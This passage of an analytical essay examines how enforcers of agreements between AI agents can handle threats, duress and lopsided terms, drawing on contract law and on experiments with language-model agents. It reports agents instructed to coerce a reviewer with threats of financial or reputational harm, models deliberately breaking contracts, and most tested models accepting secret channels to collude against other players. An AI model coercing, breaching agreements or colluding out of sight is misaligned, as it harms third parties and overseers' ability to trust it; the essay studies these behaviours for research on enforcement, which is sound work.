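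An enforcer could refuse any contract that pays an agent for not harming another. This would stop the agent that demands 1 per round in exchange for not imposing a fine. But paying an agent to do one thing also means paying it not to do something else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, paying an agent to cooperate means paying it not to defect, so a strict rule would prohibit one of the simplest ways to reach cooperation.

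In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposes a way to separate the two cases. A threat is contrived if the agent would not have taken the threatened action if it could not make threats. Otherwise, it is only a warning of what was going to happen. This is close to the definition of a threat-backed term used here. Under this test, the enforcer would allow the payment for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but not the payment for withholding a fine that lowers the agent's own payoff.

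If the enforcer knows the payoffs, it can often apply this test by checking whether the agent would benefit from the harmful action without a payment. The test doesn't prevent lopsided terms. The agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could charge 1.99 for cooperating and leave the payer with a gain of only 0.01.

### A baseline fixed in advance

The enforcer could instead record what each agent would get without contracts or pledges, and later refuse any contract that leaves an agent with less. In the one-sided-cost game, both agents would get 0. If the row player binds itself to B and offers 1.5, the column player would end up with -1.5, so the enforcer would refuse. It doesn't need to find out how the row player got the column player to agree. But the enforcer would allow a payment of 3.01, even if the column player would have held out for more without the threat.

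If a game has several equilibria, as Asymmetric Chicken does, the enforcer also has to decide which one to use as the baseline.

A fixed baseline can also become outdated. Suppose the column player's payoff at A/A falls to -2 for reasons unrelated to the row player. A payment of 2 for playing B/B would now leave it with -1, which is better than the -2 it would get by refusing, but the enforcer would block the deal because the recorded baseline is still 0. Elhauge explains that American courts may enforce a one-sided change to an existing contract if the change is fair in view of circumstances the contract did not cover. They have also required that the reason for the change be outside the control of the party asking for it, which keeps that party from creating its own excuse. An enforcer that made a similar exception would have to find out who caused the payoff to fall.

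### Threats the enforcer cannot see

An extortionist can leave its threat out of the contract. In Cleanup, an agent could threaten to freeze its partner with the tagging beam, then offer a contract under which the partner pays it for "advice". The enforcer sees only a payment for a service and two signatures. A rule against paying an agent not to do harm would not apply, because the contract mentions no harm.

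In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of pressure between language-model agents. In three of their five settings, one agent sought approval for a flawed proposal and a reviewer agent decided whether to grant it. The researchers told the first agent to use coercion and gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or expose a named person to financial or reputational harm. The reviewer learned of these consequences through system alerts.

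Instructing the first agent to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 31.2 for deception and 18.9 for persuasion. These figures somewhat overstate each method's influence, because the agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, coercion gained the first agent little overall because talks often ended without a deal.

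Most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats, but the reviewer never cited a threat as its reason for approving. An enforcer that asks agents why they signed could therefore miss a threat that worked.

Rules that compare payoffs do not depend on what agents say. A payment of 3 for worthless advice leaves the payer 3 below its baseline, so it fails any test for a minimum share. Contract law similarly treats a change to a contract with suspicion if one side takes on new obligations and gets nothing new in return. But the enforcer has to value the advice, and an extortionist can make that difficult by including something of real but uncertain worth.

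### When refusal hurts the victim

Even if the enforcer discovers the threat, refusing to collect the payment may not help. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, argue that it can leave the victim worse off. The argument has four steps:

1. A victim gives in because it would rather pay than suffer the harm.
2. If the enforcer will not collect the payment, the victim's promise to pay is worthless, so the threatener has no reason to hold back in exchange for it.
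3. The threatener then does whatever is best for it without the payment.
4. If it does best by causing the harm, the victim loses more than it would have paid. Refusing to enforce helps the victim only if the threatener would have held back.

Suppose the threatened harm is 5 and the demand is 3. Each cell gives the victim's payoff first.

| | Harming costs the threatener 1 | Harming gains the threatener 1 |
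|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer collects the payment** | -3, 3 | -3, 3 |
| **Enforcer refuses** | 0, 0 | -5, 1 |

If the threatener would lose 1 by harming the victim, it does nothing once it knows it will not be paid, and the victim keeps the 3 it would have paid. If the threatener would gain 1, it goes ahead, and the refusal leaves each agent 2 worse off. Here the contract would have prevented a harm of 5 and forgone a gain of 1, for a surplus of 4. The payment of 3 happens to split that surplus equally.

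A victim that knew all the payoffs would recognize the threat in the first case as a bluff and would not pay. *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (2003), a companion paper by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, concludes that courts should enforce every such agreement if both sides have full information, and that a credible threat should be enough to justify enforcement if they do not.

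The paper applies this to a seller who demands a higher price after costs rise. The seller's threat to break the contract is credible if

(cost of delivering) - (agreed price) > (what breaking the contract would cost the seller).

Suppose the agreed price is 10, delivery now costs the seller 13, and breaking the contract would cost the seller only 1 in damages. Delivering would lose the seller 3, so its threat to break the contract unless the buyer pays more is credible. If the buyer values the goods at 20, a new price of 15 leaves the buyer with 5 and the seller with 2. If a court would not enforce the new price, the seller breaks the contract and the buyer gets only the 1 in damages. But if damages would cost the seller 4, it would rather deliver at a loss of 3, and the buyer can safely refuse to pay more.

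### Deterring the next threat

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar recognize that refusing to enforce can also help if it deters threats. Elhauge makes deterrence the main consideration, because an agent may carry out a threat that it would never have made if threats earned nothing. It may do so to protect its reputation for following through. It may also withhold work one day at a time, accepting each day's loss because the victim is likely to give in soon. Such threats are credible, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would enforce the resulting agreements. Elhauge would not, because agents that expect to collect nothing from a threat have no reason to make one.

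In the example, victims who can make enforceable agreements lose 3 each time they are threatened. If refusing enforcement prevents a fraction q of the threats and threateners carry out the rest, the average loss is 5(1 - q). Refusal therefore helps victims on average if q is above 0.4, but victims of the threats that are still carried out lose 5 instead of 3.

Elhauge also points out that the credibility test can be circular. If an agent carries out threats only to build a reputation that will earn it payments later, its threats are credible only as long as the enforcer collects those payments. The enforcer then cannot use the threats' credibility to decide whether it should collect.

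The two sides agree more about threats that an agent deliberately makes credible, such as by binding itself in advance. Elhauge notes that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would depart from their usual test there. In *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) similarly argue that a victim should be able to cancel a commitment if the other party obtained it through investments made solely to transfer wealth to itself. The simplest remedy for an enforcer of pledges is to refuse the pledge that makes the threat credible. If the enforcer waits until the victim has signed a contract under the threat, refusing to enforce that contract may trigger the harm.

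Deterrence is likely to work less well on agents that learn by trial and error. They may have to try many threats before learning that none is profitable, and each threat they carry out harms the victim. An enforcer that is sometimes lenient would slow this learning further, because an occasional payment can keep an agent trying.

When the threatener gains 1 from harming the victim, deterrence does not apply, because the threatener would cause the harm even if it could not make threats. Elhauge would therefore allow an agreement, but might still object to its price. In Elhauge's account of changes to existing contracts, a price increase is fair if it is no more than the party needs to be willing to perform. That standard would stop the threatener from overcharging, but it would allow a payment of only just over 1 here, giving the victim almost the entire surplus.

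### Duress and unconscionability

Courts have two doctrines that roughly match the two meanings of extortionate. The first, duress, concerns how one side obtained the other's agreement. Under the American rule that Elhauge describes, a victim can cancel a contract if an improper threat left it with no reasonable alternative. A threat to do something lawful can also be improper, for example when the terms are unfair and carrying out the threat would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the threatener.

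In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen had agreed in San Francisco to work a season for $50 plus 2 cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, where the company could not replace them in time, they demanded $100. The company agreed, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the increase because it found that the fishermen had no valid reason to stop work. Elhauge thinks the result should have been different if another firm had offered them $90, because their threat to leave would then have been genuine. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar have questioned the court's version of the facts, which shows how hard it can be to work out what someone would otherwise have done, even after a trial.

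Unconscionability is closer to a rule against lopsided terms. American courts generally ask both whether one side had no meaningful choice and whether the terms unreasonably favor the other. A bad price alone is rarely enough, so the doctrine is narrower than a rule guaranteeing each side a share of the surplus. In the one-sided-cost game, a row player that pays 3.01 might be safe if the column player could have made its own offer, but less safe if the column player could only accept or refuse.

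Courts can also strike out or limit an unconscionable clause and enforce the rest. An enforcer could similarly raise the payment from 3.01 to 4.75 instead of canceling the deal. The row player, who proposed the deal, would still gain 5.25 and would rather accept that smaller share than have no deal. Any threat to walk away would therefore not be credible, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's objection has little force here.

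An enforcer could also let victims cancel a contract afterwards, as under the doctrine of duress. This could help with threats that the enforcer cannot see, because the victim knows about the threat and can report it once doing so is safe. But an agent that regrets an ordinary deal could report a threat that never happened. A right to cancel also makes the victim's promise less valuable to a threatener that would otherwise cause the harm, which is the problem Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar identify.

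### What current designs check

Developers of enforcement systems have focused on making agents keep their agreements, which agents clearly need. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents broke agreements and took advantage of cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a smart contract that holds a customer's payment and releases it when the hired agent submits cryptographic proof that it has finished. The contract replaces both the escrow service and the court, but it checks only whether the agent met the agreed condition.

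*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by checking each action before it happens. The parties write precise conditions that must hold throughout the job, and the agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that doing so will keep every condition true. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold whatever the agent intends, provided that the software and the tool descriptions are correct.

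In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, can send the passport only to the consulate, and must choose hotels that a designated AI model rates at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. Once the bookings are complete and the visa is granted, the agent proves this and the Airlock releases a €300 fee without asking the family.

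The Airlock would release €3,000 on the same proof if that were the agreed fee. It checks compliance, and Ciliberto and colleagues state that fair terms require other institutions. They suggest software that explains draft clauses in plain language and checks for outcomes the parties did not intend. This could protect an agent that has misunderstood a contract, but not one that understands a bad deal and signs it under threat. They also warn that credible commitments can strengthen threats, and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval before anyone can use an Airlock for them.

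The system could still help against some outside threats. While an agent is in the Airlock, it can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract, so it cannot retaliate by other means. This limit does not restrict the agent's owner or prevent threats made before signing. An Airlock operator could also require every contract to include a cap or a minimum share, but the operator would need the same information about payoffs as any other enforcer.

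Some agreements are too vague for a proof. For these, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes AI judges that compare an agent's work with the contract and return a pass or fail verdict, which a smart contract then acts on. Independent bodies would provide the judges, with strict testing and protection against manipulation. These judges also check compliance rather than fairness. Under the same proposal, agents would put down a deposit before high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously. That could punish threats that a pass or fail verdict doesn't cover, if the overseer found out about them.

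Wyse and colleagues have used a judge of this kind. In one version of their board game, a language model reads the whole negotiation each turn and decides whether the agreement covers a player's move. If so, the system transfers the promised chip. The judge only has to interpret the agreement, but unlike an enforcer that receives only the final contract, it also reads what the players said before they agreed. With different instructions, it could also look for threats in the negotiation, although agents that knew this would have a reason to make threats where the judge couldn't read them.

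## How language-model agents use mediators and contracts

Reinforcement-learning agents need long training under a contract to learn how to respond to it, whereas a language model can read unfamiliar terms, work out a response and write terms of its own. Researchers still decide what form those terms can take, and that choice strongly affects who gains.

### Proposals and votes

*CoopEval* compares several ways of getting language models to cooperate. The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, such as A0, to make the models less likely to recall a famous game.

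Two of the four games are familiar: the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The other two are:

- **The Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to 2.
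- **The Trust Game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, both get 10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, both get 4.

Players propose contracts and vote on them as they do with mediators, approving as many as they like. A contract takes effect only if every player also signs the winning proposal. It sets one payment for each action, the same for every player, and whoever takes that action either receives the payment from the others or pays it to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract can therefore fine defectors, but it can't include the signing payment that would give the proposer the whole surplus.

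The researchers ran every combination of models three times. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediators** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

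The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This selection removes the models that still cooperate when there is no mechanism, but removes those that fail to cooperate when there are mediators or contracts. Mediators and contracts end up working equally well. Contracts did better at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, whereas nearly all players signed the winning contract.

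The agents usually voted for a good proposal, even when some of the proposals were poor. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other agents did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did. Less capable models had more trouble with contracts in Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a separate check. GPT-4o and Qwen did worse in that game with contracts than with mediators.

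The researchers also proved that mediators and contracts can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But it is still an equilibrium for all players to reject every contract and defect. The high scores therefore depend on these models' predictions of how the others would act, and other models might predict differently.

### Who gained from the contracts

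Results differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives each model's contract results by game, on the same scale, and its average with mediators for comparison.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average, contracts | Average, mediators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini, no reasoning** | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.85 |
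| **Gemini, reasoning** | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.89 | -0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so some other player must have earned less. In the public goods game, this can happen only when another model signs the contract and then chooses the worse action. Contributing costs every player the same amount, and the contract offers every player the same payments, so the same action is best for all of them. If they all take it, the payments cancel and no model scores above 1.

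Claude's low average comes entirely from this game, and probably from one of the three repetitions. Its unscaled payoff was 0.846 with an error margin of 0.624, while the average for all six models was 1.438 with a margin of 0.003. If these margins are standard errors, the figures fit two repetitions in which Claude earned about 1.47 and one in which it lost about 0.40. In that repetition, Qwen and the two Geminis would together have gained almost exactly what Claude lost. The instructions set no limit on payments, so a few games with huge payments could have caused the whole loss. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once selection reduced the number of defectors.

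Large fines are dangerous for any agent that makes mistakes. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent a fine of 10. One always cooperates, and the other defects by mistake one time in ten. The careless agent averages 1.1, barely more than it would get from mutual defection, while its partner averages 2.8. With a fine of 1.5, both would average 1.95. The smaller fine still makes cooperation the better choice, so a transfer cap would protect the careless agent here without removing the incentive to cooperate. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in some games by working out which action was best and then randomizing anyway to "stay unpredictable".

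In the Trust Game, the contract itself can favor one player because the two roles differ. Suppose a contract makes any player that doesn't cooperate pay 5 to the other. The investor now does better by investing, whatever the partner does. But the partner does better by keeping the money and paying the 5, which leaves it with 15 instead of the 10 it would get by sharing. The investor gets 5. Each would have got 4 without the contract, so the contract adds 12 in total, and the partner gets 11 of that, or 92%. With a payment above 10, the partner would have shared and each player would have got 10.

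Lopsided contracts may account for some of the Gemini models' gains in this game. Claude's proposals for the game made full cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' proposals. The average scores don't show how much of the gains came from lopsided contracts and how much came from other players' mistakes.

The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, both earned more with contracts than with mediators. The gap between the best and worst model was about the same, 0.69 with contracts and 0.63 with mediators. An agent that misunderstands a mediator can't lose points to it, but still misses the gains from cooperation if it doesn't delegate.

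### When only one player needs help

The players in most of these games start from equal positions. Wyse and colleagues put one player in a much stronger position on half of the 80 boards in their game.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a 4-by-4 board from one corner to the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the tile's color. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. The shortest route takes six steps, so a player that follows it using only its own chips finishes with ten chips and 70 points (20 for arriving and 5 for each remaining chip). A player that never arrives scores 0. On the asymmetric boards, Red can take such a route with its own chips, but Blue needs at least one red chip to arrive.

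In each game, two copies of the same model played each other, with instructions to be selfish. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. In one version of the game, players swapped chips immediately. In the other, they promised to pay for each other's later moves, and could break those promises. The researchers then added one of three contracts to each version:

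- **Coded tile contract:** The players agree which tiles each will pay for, and a program moves the chips when the time comes. A player that can't pay scores 0.
- **Written tile contract:** The players make the same kind of agreement, but the language-model judge described earlier interprets it.
- **Points contract:** A player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

The table shows averages over the six models. Joint reward is a share of the highest possible total, and inequality runs from 0 for equal scores to 0.5 when one player gets everything. The first three columns cover all the boards. The last column covers only the asymmetric boards and gives the share of games in which both players did better than they would have without interacting.

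| | Joint reward | Inequality | Both reach the goal | Both do better than alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises, no contract** | 0.77 | 0.18 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded tile contract | 0.89 | 0.12 | 79% | 6% |
| Written tile contract | 0.75 | 0.21 | 57% | 9% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 0.17 | 62% | 10% |
| **Immediate swaps, no contract** | 0.81 | 0.18 | 65% | 20% |
| Coded tile contract | 0.84 | 0.16 | 71% | 17% |
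| Written tile contract | 0.73 | 0.21 | 53% | 13% |
| Points contract | 0.82 | 0.17 | 66% | 26% |

The coded tile contract raised the joint reward and reduced inequality, but the two players rarely both did better than they would have alone. This is partly because an even exchange doesn't benefit Red. If Blue needs one red chip and gives one blue chip for it, both can finish with 70 points, but Red would have scored 70 without the trade, while Blue would have scored 0. In 49% of the coded contracts on asymmetric boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of tiles. In the version with promises, these contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's.

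An equal exchange of chips can therefore be a lopsided term by the definition used here, and it favors the weaker player. A payment that looks extortionate can also leave the payer with most of the surplus, as happened in one points contract between two copies of GPT-4.1. Blue needed a single red chip, which was worth only 5 points to Red. Red first demanded 20 points for helping, and they negotiated a deal in which Blue would pay 18 and receive nothing if Red reached the goal. If both players then reach the goal by the shortest route, Red finishes with 83 points and Blue with 57. Red gains 13 over playing alone and Blue gains 57, so Blue keeps 81% of the surplus.

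Wyse and colleagues call points contracts highly unequal because in 39% of those on asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive points. That figure measures who would receive points rather than how the players would divide the surplus. The 20-point cap protects Blue considerably, because Red can gain at most 15 of the 70-point surplus by selling a single chip for points alone.

The models may have treated Blue well because they bargained badly. Red did better with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which were associated with a net gain of 7.4 points from the contract. GPT-4.1 also secured a net 12.9 points for Red when it could see Blue's position, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't. More capable models might detect their advantage more often, which would make a cap matter more.

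Red's usual ultimatum was that it would go on alone. This isn't a threat by the definition used here, since Blue would score 0 without Red anyway. Red could not make refusal worse than that. Players in *CoopEval* also had no way to make refusing a contract worse than having no contract, because one refusal restored the original game. High acceptance rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how language models respond to contracts offered under a threat.

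### When agents break their promises

Enforcement can also protect an agent from a partner that takes its help and gives nothing back. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen3-30B on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises to pay, and it averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. A coded tile contract stopped Qwen from exploiting its partner and raised both averages, to 65.2 for Qwen and 48.5 for GPT-4.1.

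Written contracts worked less well because agents relied too heavily on what they had written. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games with a written contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one. On boards where each player needed the other, contracts usually covered slightly too few tiles, so the players still had to trade. But agents with written contracts made fewer offers, and when they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for coded contracts. Misreading by the judge was not the cause. Only three of the 1,155 moves it approved under written contracts were mistakes, though this check doesn't count moves it wrongly rejected.

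*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests what newer models do when nobody enforces their agreements. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for weekly deliveries, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and production. In some environments, ingredient prices vary, stock spoils or deliveries fall short. A language model translates the contract into precise conditions, which the researchers use only to score the agents' behavior. No court or program collects missed payments and the agents can't renegotiate, so an agent's only defense is to stop paying or delivering.

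The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers measured breach separately from negotiating skill by giving the models 180 prepared contracts and pairing them with simple programs, one of which kept the agreement for as long as its partner did. Among customers, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first most often, in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after it had received all the food. Gemini was the most reliable caterer, breaking the contract first in 16% of games.

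A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly by a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. The figure was 55.6% for caterers, who could also fail through bad luck or poor planning. Agents broke easy contracts about as readily as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. The profit from breaking contracts was modest, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 366 as a customer and a program that kept its agreements averaging 344.

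Breach fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers told agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. But an agent's partner can't check the agent's instructions, and the agent's owner may profit from leaving these out. An enforcer can easily prevent the typical breach by holding the customer's last payment in escrow until the food arrives.

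The models also agreed to some contracts that were worse than no deal, a problem that enforcement would not have solved. When they negotiated with one another, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but 15.1% of these contracts left at least one side worse off on average than having no deal, even if both sides kept to the terms. Such contracts were concentrated in the two environments with the most uncertainty. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

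These agents signed freely but misjudged what the contract was worth. The usual argument that a signature protects an agent assumes that the agent knows its payoff from signing and from refusing, and here that assumption failed about one time in seven. An enforcer that carried out these contracts exactly as written would have held the losing side to a bad deal. The three models also failed to add clauses for bad luck, such as moving a missed delivery to the following week, unless the researchers prompted them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

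### Agreements at other agents' expense

*CoopEval* warns that cooperation between some agents can be collusion against others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether language models would agree to collude. They offered one agent in each group of four either a secret channel for talking to a partner or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse, and if it accepted, its chosen partner could refuse too.

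Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Removing the instruction to maximize points made little difference to most models, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open models use the tools in two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what the cards are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Once two agents had a secret channel, they challenged other players' claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. Nearly three quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. In a text version of Cleanup, the allies kept earning rewards while the scores of the two outsiders largely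 stopped growing.

Both allies had consented, so requiring every party's consent would not have helped the outsiders. The same problem arises when bidders pay each other to lose an auction, since the auctioneer has no veto. The study is weaker evidence about whether agents accept terms that are unfair to them, because the agents that accepted these tools expected to gain from them. It does suggest that recognizing a term as unfair isn't enough to make a model reject it.

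How often the models refused also depended heavily on the offer's wording. When the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the secret channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, all the larger models accepted it 16% of the time or less.

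An agent that wants a partner for such a scheme has no reason to include the warning. An enforcer could add one, but it would first have to recognize how the agreement affects agents that haven't signed it. If every player in the game must sign, as *CoopEval* requires for contracts, the enforcer doesn't have to make that judgment, but any one player can block a deal that would benefit the rest.
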